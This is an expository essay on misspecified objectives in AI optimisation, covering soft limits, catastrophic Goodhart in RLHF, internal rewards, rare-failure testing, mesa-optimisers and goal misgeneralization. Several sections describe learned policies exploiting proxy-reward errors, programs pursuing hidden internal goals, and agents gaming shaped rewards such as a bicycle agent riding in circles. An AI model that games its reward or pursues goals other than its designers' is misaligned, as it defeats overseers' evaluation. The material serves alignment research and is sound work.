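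The proof constructs a suitable Û by scaling the true utility down by a factor η and adding zero-mean random noise. As the pressure rises from zero, the true value initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance of true value among the default policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough amount of pressure helps.

The theorem shows only that a suitable function and a suitable pressure exist. The function in the proof is the true utility plus unbiased noise, while a designer's mistakes are usually systematic. The gain over V₀ may also be tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the best λ. For an arbitrary Û, the initial effect of pressure on true value has the same sign as the covariance between Û and U across the default policies. If policies that score well under Û tend to be worse under U, the true value falls from the start.

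### A soft limit on the mail sorter

The three mail procedures show the whole curve. Under Û, r1, r2 and r3 have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, but r3 misroutes so many letters that its true quality is 0.3. Suppose the deadline is 8 seconds, long enough for any one of them to finish, and the default is to pick one uniformly at random.

| Pressure λ | Chance of r1 | Chance of r2 | Chance of r3 | Expected Û | Expected U |
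|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 31.0% | 56.4% | 0.575 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11.8% | 87.6% | 0.673 | 0.323 |
| no limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.700 | 0.300 |

As λ increases, expected Û keeps rising, but true quality peaks near λ = 3 and falls below that of random choice at about λ = 7.6. At first, pressure helps mainly by making r1, the worst procedure, less likely. Later it mostly moves probability from r2 to r3. Even at its best, the soft limit improves true quality by only 0.016 over random choice.

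The default matters more than the pressure here. If the default gives r2 a 90% chance and the others 5% each, the true quality is 0.476 at λ = 3 and still 0.441 at λ = 10. If the default splits the probability evenly between r2 and r3, the true quality starts at 0.4 and any pressure lowers it.

### Slow hardware is a different kind of limit

The hard deadline of 6 seconds gives a true quality of 0.5, well above anything the soft limit achieved from equal probabilities, even though the designer maximises Û without restraint. The deadline works because the procedure that Û overrates happens to be the slowest. With 4 seconds, only r1 can finish and the true quality falls to 0.2, which is worse than picking at random with the longer deadline.

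Both restrictions are called bounded rationality. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) uses the term for an agent that maximises expected utility minus a penalty on its KL divergence from a default. A bounded-optimal agent in Russell and Subramanian's sense maximises Û over a smaller class of programs, with no default or penalty.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a standard division of the ways a trained model falls short of its training objective. *Approximation error* arises because the class of possible models doesn't contain the ideal one, *estimation error* because the training data are finite, and *optimisation error* because training stops short of the best model in the class. Slow hardware mainly causes approximation error. A soft limit deliberately introduces optimisation error, and it makes the agent safer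 only if the starting point was safe.

How far Goldilocks' law applies to current practice depends partly on whether the agent's default behavior is safe. Marklund and colleagues interpret two common constraints on AI systems, keeping them close to the pretrained model and stopping training early, as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. But a pretrained language model already contains a great deal of information about the world. Its default behavior is very different from that of a random network that leaves a robot lying on the floor, so its safety needs separate evidence.

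### Randomness as insurance

Another argument for restraint does not depend on a benign default. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is based on the policy's entropy in each state, which is the average of log(1/probability) over its actions and is highest when all actions are equally likely. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that a policy's score with this bonus equals the reward it would get if an adversary chose the worst reward function for it from a certain set.

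In the notation used here, let Û(s, a) be the specified reward for action a in state s, and Ũ a candidate for the true one. For a policy π and a suitable constant ε, the set of candidates is

R(π) = { Ũ : E_π[ Σ_t log ∫ exp(Û(s_t, a′) − Ũ(s_t, a′)) da′ ] ≤ ε }

and the result is

min over Ũ in R(π) of E_π[ Σ_t Ũ(s_t, a_t) ] = E_π[ Σ_t ( Û(s_t, a_t) + H(π in state s_t) ) ]

The integral is over all actions, or a sum if there are finitely many. Because of the exponential, a sharp drop in one action's reward uses up much more of the adversary's allowance than small drops in several. The set therefore contains reward functions that are nowhere much lower than Û. If the true reward is in the set, the policy earns at least its regularised score.

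The guarantee covers a set that depends on the policy, so the adversary can concentrate on the states and actions that the agent visits most. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the policy is robust only when the weight on entropy is fairly large. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives a related result in the other direction. For any collection of reward functions, some reward has a maximum-entropy policy that best protects against the worst member of the collection. But finding that reward requires solving the robust problem anyway. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), as its title indicates, also interprets penalties on policies in terms of an adversary.

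The same idea gives a guarantee for the mail sorter. A standard inequality for the KL divergence implies that, for any distribution P over programs,

V_U(P) ≥ V_Û(P) − (1/λ)·D(P ‖ P₀) − (1/λ)·log Σ P₀(l)·exp(λ·(V_Û(l) − V_U(l)))

where the sum runs over all programs l. The first two terms on the right are the agent's regularised score. The last is the price of the designer's error, weighted by how often the *default* would choose each program. From equal probabilities, the guaranteed true quality is 0.333 at λ = 3 and 0.310 at λ = 10, close to the actual values of 0.349 and 0.323. A designer could not have calculated these guarantees without already knowing how far Û overrates r3.

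### When rare errors are enormous

The exponential in that last term makes the guarantee fragile. If the default has a small chance of producing an outcome that Û enormously overrates, the sum can be infinite for every positive λ, in which case the inequality gives no finite bound.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score well on a reward model learned from human judgements and penalise KL divergence from the original model. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of values above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the original model, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence.

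Suppose the error in the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that raises this to one answer in a thousand gains at least about 1 unit of expected reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Making larger errors more likely can produce the same gain with less divergence: raising the chance of an error above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million takes only 0.000013 nats. The rest of the agent's answers hardly change, so the true utility stays about the same, provided that it has no heavy tail. If the error instead has a light tail that shrinks as e^(−t), the same gain requires about 1 nat, however large the errors the policy makes more likely.

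Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the true utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's true utility grows without bound as the penalty weakens. They think real reward models violate the independence condition.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the small language model Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions were roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search for very high-scoring strings found none with enough reward to justify the penalty. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 units of reward and incur a penalty of more than 13 nats.

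This is fairly reassuring about these two reward models, but Kwa and colleagues warn that other sources of reward may behave differently. The disastrous policies they describe are only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not find them. A bounded reward function rules them out. Any real program class is finite, so its utilities have a maximum and, strictly speaking, no heavy tail, but their range can still be wide enough for the same failure to occur in practice.

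### Can the designer find the turning point?

If true utility rises and then falls during optimization, the obvious remedy is to stop optimizing at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for this from the geometry of policies. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The points for all policies fill a region with flat faces and corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's value depends on how far along that direction its point lies.

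Suppose the true reward points due east and the proxy points north-east. Training starts inside the region and heads north-east, so at first it also moves east. Then it hits a wall that runs north-north-west. It can only get further north-east by following the wall, which takes it back west, so the proxy keeps rising, more slowly, while the true reward falls. Each new wall slows the proxy's rise and may turn training in a direction that lowers the true reward, which is why a drop becomes more likely as pressure increases.

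The stopping rule uses that slowdown. Let θ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (steepest possible gain per unit of distance)

In the example, the steepest gain is 1 and sin(45°) is 0.71. Along the wall, the proxy gains only 0.38 per unit of distance, so training stops at the wall, just before the true reward starts to fall.

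In the experiments, the rule prevented the drop in every case, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It gave up this much because it has to guard against every possible true reward within the angle, and most of them would have kept rising. For example, if the true reward had pointed due north, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, following the wall would have been right.

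The guarantee depends on θ and fails if the true angle is larger than the designer's limit. In the worst case, the result is then as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data used to learn the reward or, if experts can judge the true reward at some cost, measuring it directly.

Maier and colleagues claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They draw on two mathematical studies, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, in which the effect of strong optimisation depends on the tails of the true utility and of the error. If the true utility has the heavier tail, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the true utility's, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Maier and colleagues argue that designers cannot know the error's tail because they cannot write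 the true utility down as a formula.

The stopping rule assumes a bound on θ, so it doesn't contradict this claim. But "cannot write down" does not imply "cannot know". A supervisor who has no formula for good mail sorting can still say whether a particular letter went to the right bin, and enough of these judgements give an estimate of the average error. Tails are much harder to estimate because they depend on events too rare to appear in a sample. The claim is therefore more convincing for rare, enormous errors than for the moderate, systematic ones in the mail sorter.

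Maier and colleagues propose limiting optimisation, either by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity. Stopping early runs into the problem they raise themselves, because the margin has to be measured from a point that, on their account, nobody can find. Restricting capacity is a hard limit, and its effect depends on which behaviour the smaller model can no longer produce.

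### How limits make the error worse

The overrated procedure in the mail sorter was slow, but shortcuts are often quick. Suppose the designer again counts letters routed to a delivery bin and can choose among three procedures. A guesser takes 2 seconds and routes 60 letters in 100, 40 of them correctly, so its quality is 0.6 under Û and 0.2 under U. Procedure r2 takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5 under both. A careful reader takes 7 seconds and routes 80 letters, all correctly, for a quality of 0.8 under both. With 8 seconds available, maximizing Û selects the careful reader, so the misspecification is harmless and the regret is zero. With only 6 seconds, the careful reader is too slow, and maximizing Û selects the guesser over r2, which makes the misspecification harmful, with a regret of 0.3.

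Limits on perception can do the same. Suppose a mail sorter either delivers or rejects each letter, and 30 of every 100 letters have a yellow sticker showing that the recipient has moved. Delivering an ordinary letter is worth 1, and rejecting any letter is worth 0. Delivering a stickered letter to the old address is really worth −3, but the designer writes −0.3. With a colour camera, the best program under either utility delivers the 70 ordinary letters and rejects the rest, so the designer's mistake has no effect.

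With a black-and-white camera that cannot pick out the stickers, the program has to treat all letters alike. Delivering everything scores 70 − 9 = 61 under Û but 70 − 90 = −20 under U, and rejecting everything scores 0 under both. The best program under Û therefore delivers everything, and its regret under U is 20. Û still ranks the options correctly for each single letter, but it misranks them when a coarse representation forces the program to trade some letters off against others, because the size of the penalty then matters.

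A wrong utility can also cause the designer to choose a coarse representation. Suppose the colour camera is available but slows the sorter down, so that it earns 50 per 100 letters instead of 70. The black-and-white program scores 61 under Û, so the designer chooses it over the colour program. Under U, however, it scores −20 and the colour program scores 50, so the regret is now 70. If the designer later corrects the penalty but keeps the black-and-white camera, the best available program rejects every letter and scores 0, which recovers only 20 of the 70.

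Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses a similar loss in prediction algorithms. When users care more about some mistakes than others, a developer can build those preferences into training, or can train the algorithm to give accurate probabilities and let users apply their preferences afterwards. For example, a user who considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm should act whenever the probability is above 20%. Without limits on learning, the two methods lead to the same decisions. In practice, training also includes penalties on complexity, which pull predictions towards the middle. Training with built-in preferences may then merge cases with probabilities of 10% and 40% into a single score, and no later rule based on that score can treat them differently.

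Gans proves that training a predictor to give accurate probabilities is at least as good for every user as training it to weight some mistakes more heavily, provided that the weighting makes additional information less valuable to the learner. This condition can fail for some common weightings, which may even preserve more information. Weighting can also be better when users find it hard to apply the right cut-off themselves. The theorem is about predictors and their users, so we can extend it to agents that act over time only by analogy. The mail sorter suggests that the analogy holds where a program has to give up one distinction to keep another, since the specified utility then determines which distinctions survive.

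## Can a limited agent do better with a goal that differs from its designer's?

A chess program that looks only a few moves ahead rarely sees the end of the game, so for most of the game a reward for winning gives it no guidance, while a reward for taking the queen does. Rewarding captures can therefore help the program play, as long as the designer still judges programs by the results of their games, since counting captures is a bad way to choose between them. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) uses this example to separate two jobs that a single reward function usually does in reinforcement learning: evaluating the agent and guiding it.

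The *internal reward* is the signal that the agent maximises. Designers usually make it equal to their own objective, but a limited agent can do better on that objective with a different internal reward.

### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto posed the problem of choosing the best internal reward in 2009. In their version evolution takes the designer's place, and an animal's fitness is the objective. Sorg restates the problem for a human designer. Let G(R) be the program that results when the designer gives internal reward R to some learning or planning algorithm, and let 𝓡 be the set of rewards the designer is willing to try. The optimal internal reward is

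R* = argmax V_U(G(R)), with R ranging over 𝓡

The internal reward affects only what the agent does, and the designer evaluates the result using the utility U. If 𝓡 includes the designer's reward, R* is by definition at least as good as that reward. How much better it is depends on the algorithm's limits and on the environment.

This is bounded optimality over a class of programs that all run the same algorithm, each with a different reward from 𝓡. Sorg proves that for one kind of planner, which favours high-scoring actions but chooses with some randomness, a suitable reward function can produce any policy, even if the planner's model of its environment is wrong. A designer can assign a reward of 0 to the desired action in each state and −1 to every other action, so that the "goal" just specifies what to do in each state. The proof doesn't account for the memory and computation that such a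 reward requires, which could use up all of a small machine's resources.

### Six types of agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) compare six types of agent in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, scoring each by the designer's objective. An agent's "settings" are everything about it except its reward, such as its learning rate or how many steps ahead it plans.

| | Settings the designer happens to prefer | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
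|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | A: conventional | B: θ-optimal | C: θ-unbounded |
| Best internal reward | D: F-optimal | E: boundedly optimal | F: unbounded |

Each step right or down gives the designer more options, so it can't lower the score. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that for many environments and limits, E scores strictly higher than B. A good internal reward would then recover part of the difference between B and C, which is the score lost to the limits.

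They expect no such gain when the agent has no limits. The unlimited settings include every possible way of acting, so agent C already does as well as possible on the designer's objective, and F can't improve on it. (The paper has "E and F" here, but its reasoning concerns C and F, and Sorg makes the claim about that pair in the dissertation.) So the value of a separate internal reward should shrink as the machine improves.

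Finding B or E exactly is intractable, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D.

### A bird that plans only a few steps ahead

In the first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. One worm lies at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

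The bird sees everything, learns by counting how its actions change the world, and plans d steps ahead. From the worst starting point, it needs d = 8 to foresee a reward. With a smaller d, it often scores every action zero and then moves at random.

The internal reward adds a second term:

R = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The novelty term is worth 0.5 for an action last taken 2 steps ago and 0.95 for one last taken 20 steps ago. With a positive β_c, a bird that can't foresee a worm searches the corridors systematically.

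Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps in 200 trials. The best internal reward never did worse than the designer's. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan and ignores any reward, or from depth 8 on, where the designer's reward already leads to optimal behaviour. At the depths in between it helped a great deal, in some cases improving performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

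### A bird that cannot see the worm

In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead but sees a worm only when standing on it. It also treats what it sees as the complete state of the world, so it keeps no record of which corridors it has found empty.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
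| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird with the designer's reward ate one or two worms in a run of 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. Sorg explains that it tends to get stuck exploring the same place. New worms never appear where the last one was, so a bird that keeps returning there can go without food.

The best internal reward has a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty. The novelty weight must be large to outweigh the bird's mistaken predictions that food is nearby. With this reward, the bird eats about 65% as much as the unbounded agent, which tracks where the worm could still be, even though the bird's own model remains useless for finding worms.

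A related experiment has a dark room in the middle of the grid, where the bird can't tell two locations apart. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. It eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward penalises the bird for visiting places where its model has made errors. With this reward, the bird walks around the room and eats 0.0895 worms per step. The best agent that never enters the room eats 0.0903.

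Sorg and colleagues also tried this internal reward in a different grid, where a fan blows the bird away from the worm and breaks another assumption in the bird's model. There, the bird earned 0.0782 with the reward from the dark room, 0.0806 with a reward tuned to the new grid, and 0.0335 with the designer's own reward. An internal reward can therefore help in a new environment if it addresses a weakness the agent still has. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from two very similar toy worlds.

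### Why a different goal need not be an error

The second bird's reward gives novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, although the designer cares only about eating. Yet replacing it with the designer's reward would almost stop the bird from eating. A difference between the agent's goal and the designer's is therefore not by itself an error. It is justified if the designer chose the internal reward based on its results under the right utility. Goals that arise unintended in training lack this justification.

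The best internal reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg's dissertation describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and use it to get a fish, worth 1. The agent learns by trial and error and lives for a fixed number of steps. Sorg searched for the best internal reward for each lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. An agent with a lifespan between 12,000 and 25,000 steps has time to learn it but not enough time to benefit. The best internal reward for these lifespans is high for worms and strongly negative for fish. From 26,000 steps on, it is high for fish and negative for worms, so that eating worms, the bait, does not distract the agent from fishing. An agent with the designer's own ranking switches to fishing only at a lifespan of about 40,000 steps, even though Sorg allowed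 it the best constant added to every reward.

### What happens when the limit is lifted

Sorg also compared the progress of two agents, one with the reward that is best for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and the other with the reward that is best for 26,000. The first soon finds the worms and stays with them, earning 0.04 per step. The second earns little until it has learned to fish, but it has overtaken the first by step 26,000. If the designer extends the first agent's life without changing its reward, the agent keeps eating worms and falls further behind, so the reward that was best under one limit is a bad one under a looser limit.

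The limit in that test is time. It is an inference that limits on computation can have the same effect, but the last experiment by Sorg and colleagues suggests how. A robot arm with two links has to swing its tip above a line in as few steps as possible, and the designer's reward is −1 per step. The best internal reward was roughly h − 0.1, where h is the height of the tip on a scale from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. This reward helped the agent at every resolution of its value estimates except the coarsest.

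The episode ends when the tip crosses the line, and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. A more capable agent that could keep the tip at an average height above 0.1 without crossing the line would therefore earn more the longer it delayed. If the arm can physically do this, which is an open question, the reward would lead that agent never to finish, even though it helps a weaker agent finish sooner.

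Sorg recounts a similar case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added a small reward for moving in the right direction but no matching penalty for moving in the wrong direction, so the agent rode in circles.

Not every internal reward should go wrong in this way. In the dark room, the penalty depends on how badly the bird predicts what happens next. If the designer installs a better sensor, the bird's model becomes accurate, the penalty almost disappears, and the bird can take the short way through the room. The novelty reward doesn't depend on the limit it makes up for, so a bird with better eyesight would still get it for revisiting neglected corridors and might make detours when it could go straight to the worm.

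Sorg cites a human parallel from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. People are bad at telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones, and a mistake can be fatal, so evolution has made many people afraid of snakes in general. The fear persists even after someone tells them that a particular snake is harmless.

### Rewards that leave the ideal behaviour unchanged

A designer who expects to upgrade the machine can choose from a safer class of internal rewards. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which additions to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged in any environment. The designer assigns a number L(s), called a potential, to each state s, and adds

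γ·L(s′) − L(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over H steps, nearly all of these terms cancel:

Σ γ^t·(γ·L(s_{t+1}) − L(s_t)) = γ^H·L(s_H) − L(s_0)

As H grows, the first term on the right vanishes if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and an unlimited agent behaves as it did before. If γ were 1, riding the bicycle in circles would add nothing to the total, because each circle ends at the potential where it began.

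For an agent that plans only H steps ahead, the first term does matter. It amounts to an estimate of how good the position is at the end of the search, like those chess programs have long used. This can help a limited agent a good deal, but Sorg shows that it can be less effective than an unrestricted internal reward.

He tested both kinds of reward on the board game Othello, with a planner that simulates 100 lines of play before each move. When the planner looked 16 moves ahead, the unrestricted reward won more often than any of the potential-based ones he tried. It had no advantage at 2 moves, and at 32 moves the best rewards of the two kinds were statistically indistinguishable. Using only rewards that preserve the ideal behaviour can therefore reduce the performance of an agent with limited computation, though not always.

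### Tuning the reward while the agent runs

An algorithm can also keep adjusting the internal reward as the agent acts. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the planner as a procedure that converts a reward function into action probabilities, so the weights in the reward function indirectly control behaviour. After each action, their algorithm receives the designer's reward. If recent actions led to a high reward, it adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely.

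In a slightly different version of the worm grid, this tuning brought planners of every depth close to the best possible score, provided they had a separate weight for each combination of observation and action. It worked even for a bird whose model left out the walls between the corridors, although learning then took more than ten times as long. Such an agent should also adapt if its hardware improves, because the tuning continues. But the method climbs towards a local optimum and may miss a better reward.

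Tuning the internal reward uses computing time that the agent could have spent on planning. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call it *weak mitigation* when some internal reward beats the designer's, ignoring the computing time needed to find it. *Strong mitigation* requires the agent to do better than it would with the designer's reward even when that time is counted. In their design, an inner agent acts while an outer agent learns which reward to give it, using the designer's reward as its own.

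Bratman and colleagues gave nested and conventional agents the same processor time per decision. They report that the nested agents did better in Othello and in several small environments. The benefit therefore doesn't come only from failing to count the computation used to search for a reward, though most of the test environments were built to illustrate the effect and so favoured the method. A designer who finds a good reward once can also spread the computation for that search over years of use.

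### The designer's objective still has to be right

Every method in this section tunes the internal reward against the designer's objective and assumes that this objective is correct. Sorg states this assumption explicitly and leaves the problem of finding out what the designer really wants to other research. He illustrates the problem with a designer who rewards a self-driving car for reaching its destination and penalises it for crashing, then finds it driving on the shoulder because nobody told it not to. Bratman and colleagues also take the objective as known.

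If the designer tunes against a wrong utility Û, the search finds the internal reward that scores best under Û. This compensates for the agent's limits but doesn't correct the misspecification, and it can make the outcome worse. Suppose the designer of the mail sorter counts letters sent to a delivery bin, and the sorter has 8 seconds per letter but looks only 6 seconds ahead when choosing a procedure. It can't foresee any reward from r3, which takes 7 seconds, so it runs r2.

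The designer now looks for a better internal reward and finds that a bonus for starting r3 raises the count from 50 letters in 100 to 70. By the designer's measure, the short planning horizon no longer does any harm. But the true quality falls from 0.5 to 0.3, because the short horizon, like the 6-second deadline, had kept out r3's guesses.

The method does make the designer's task easier in one respect, because the objective only has to score what the agent has done, not guide it at each step. Sorg notes that the objective can depend on facts the agent cannot observe. The mail sorter's designer could have people open the bins after each trial run and check the addresses. If each misrouted letter counted as −1, the bonus for r3 would lower the score from 50 to 30, and the search would reject the bonus.

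## What can go wrong where the environment distribution puts little weight?

A bounded-optimal program has the best average score, so it may do almost anything in environments that hardly affect the average, even if the designer has the utility exactly right. A designer who opens a mail sorter's bins after a trial run can't see how it would handle kinds of letter that weren't in the trial.

### Probability zero

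A program's value V is the sum of its utility in each environment E, weighted by the probability p(E). Replacing one program with another changes each term by p(E) times the difference in utility in that environment. If p(E) is zero, the term is always zero, so an error in Û that affects only such environments can't change which program is best. But even with a correct Û, programs that differ only in those environments have the same V, and the designer may end up with any of them.

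Suppose the mail sorter's designer assumes that every letter has a domestic address. Even if Û awarded a million points for putting a foreign letter in the wrong bin, the designer would still choose the same program. When the first foreign letter arrives, the result depends on how the sorter's networks happen to respond to an unfamiliar address. The fault is in the environment distribution, and because regret is calculated with that same distribution, the error in Û causes no regret.

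Probability and utility enter V only as a product, so mistakes in either can have the same effect. A designer who thinks a disaster is ten times rarer than it is will make almost the same choice as one who thinks it is ten times milder.

### What a small memory leaves out

Suppose program A earns 0.001 more than program B in every ordinary environment, but L less in an environment with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Program A has the higher value as long as

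0.9999 × 0.001 > 0.0001 × L

which holds for any L below 9.999. A flaw in the rare environment must therefore cost about 10 units to outweigh a gain of 0.001 everywhere else. If utilities run from 0 to 1, no flaw can cost that much.

Suppose 1 letter in 10,000 contains a key, which jams the sorter unless the program rejects the letter. A jam loses 8 units of utility, as much as losing 8 letters. The machine has room for one more routine, either a key detector or a routine for smudged digits that adds 0.001 units on every ordinary letter. The detector would add only 0.0001 × 8 = 0.0008 units per letter on average, so the best program reads smudged digits and jams on keys, even though the designer's utility is correct and the regret is zero. With more memory, the best program would include both routines.

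Now suppose the true penalty for a jam is 50 letters, but the designer wrote 8 by mistake. The detector is then worth 0.005 per letter, and leaving it out causes a regret of 0.004. The designer still chooses the same program as before, and it jams on the same letters. A rare failure therefore does not prove that the utility is misspecified, since a correct utility and a small memory can also produce it. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out the true penalty for a jam.

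### How many clean trials are enough?

A designer who worries about rare failures can run the agent many times and look for them. If the agent fails with probability q in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the designer needs enough trials that an agent with exactly that failure rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

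0.9999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

To be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below q, a designer needs about 3/q trials without a failure, or 30,000 trials when q is one in 10,000. A thousand trials without a failure are weak evidence, because an agent that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has a 90% chance of passing them all. If the agent fails once during testing, the designer needs about 47,000 trials in total for the same confidence. An agent that passes 30,000 trials could still fail almost 100 times in a million uses.

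*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer trials. For each test query, the method estimates how likely the model is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries. A query with a 1% chance of a harmful answer is informative even if the model answers it safely during the test. When the method used a sample of 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

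### When the tests miss what matters

The 30,000-trial calculation assumes that the test letters come from the same distribution as the letters the sorter will handle later. If a nearby hotel starts posting back its guests' keys, letters with keys might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and jams would become 100 times as common. If the test letters contain no keys, no number of trials will reveal the problem.

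The forecasting method has the same weakness. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports a test that scored toxic prompts by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest scores in deployment for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune a model until a small sample of inputs predicts its worst results on a much larger one. But both samples come from the same collection, so a kind of input missing from that collection could still produce worse results than predicted.

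The agent's own actions can also change which situations arise. In Russell and Subramanian's formalism, each action helps determine the next state, so two programs in the same environment may face different situations. The procedure r3 misroutes 20 illegible letters in every 100, so its error rate in a test on fresh letters is 20%. Suppose that 100 fresh letters arrive each day, and that each misrouted letter comes back the next day, still illegible, and r3 misroutes it again. On the fifth day, the sorter handles 180 letters and misroutes 100 of them, or 56%.

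The definition of V can cover this case because V scores complete histories and the designer can include the returned letters in the environment, but a test on independent fresh letters leaves them out.

### Programs with goals of their own

A program may also score best on the distribution because it pursues a different goal that leads to the same behaviour there. The standard account of how this could happen comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, because it searches through programs, and the program it finds may be another. With O_base for the training objective and O_mesa for the objective inside the program, they write

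θ* = argmax E(O_base(π_θ)), where π_θ = argmax E(O_mesa(π | θ))

The program's parameters are θ, and its policy is π_θ. Training selects θ by how well π_θ scores on O_base, so training affects O_mesa only through the policy's results.

Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward. If later mazes have blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may go to the red objects.

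Sometimes the training environment contains enough information to tell two goals apart, but selecting agents by their results can't distinguish them. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else does. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score.

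Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of when a program would contain a search at all. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each needing a different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimisation. Building a program that does x bits of search on each task uses up f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest over the N tasks. Each task then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

Each additional bit of search takes away f′(x)/N bits of tuning from each task, so adding it is worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N. If each bit of search uses 50 bits of training, search is worthwhile with 100 kinds of task but not with 20.

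A machine with little time per decision can't search much, which favours fixed rules over an internal goal. But if a program does search, a simple proxy goal saves it work. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, a calculation that pain makes unnecessary. A designer can get the same benefit by deliberately giving a limited agent a different internal reward, but in this case nobody has chosen the proxy or checked its effects.

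An agent's limits can also hide a wrong goal. In another of their examples, a cleaning robot wants as little matter as possible to exist and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well until it learns more about the world.

These arguments are theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that no system at the time produced dangerous optimisers of this kind. They also acknowledged that "optimiser" has no general, precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

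### The coin at the end of the level

In the classic experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. As described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training used 100,000 computer-generated levels and 200 million time steps, and the coin was always at the right-hand end.

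When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it.

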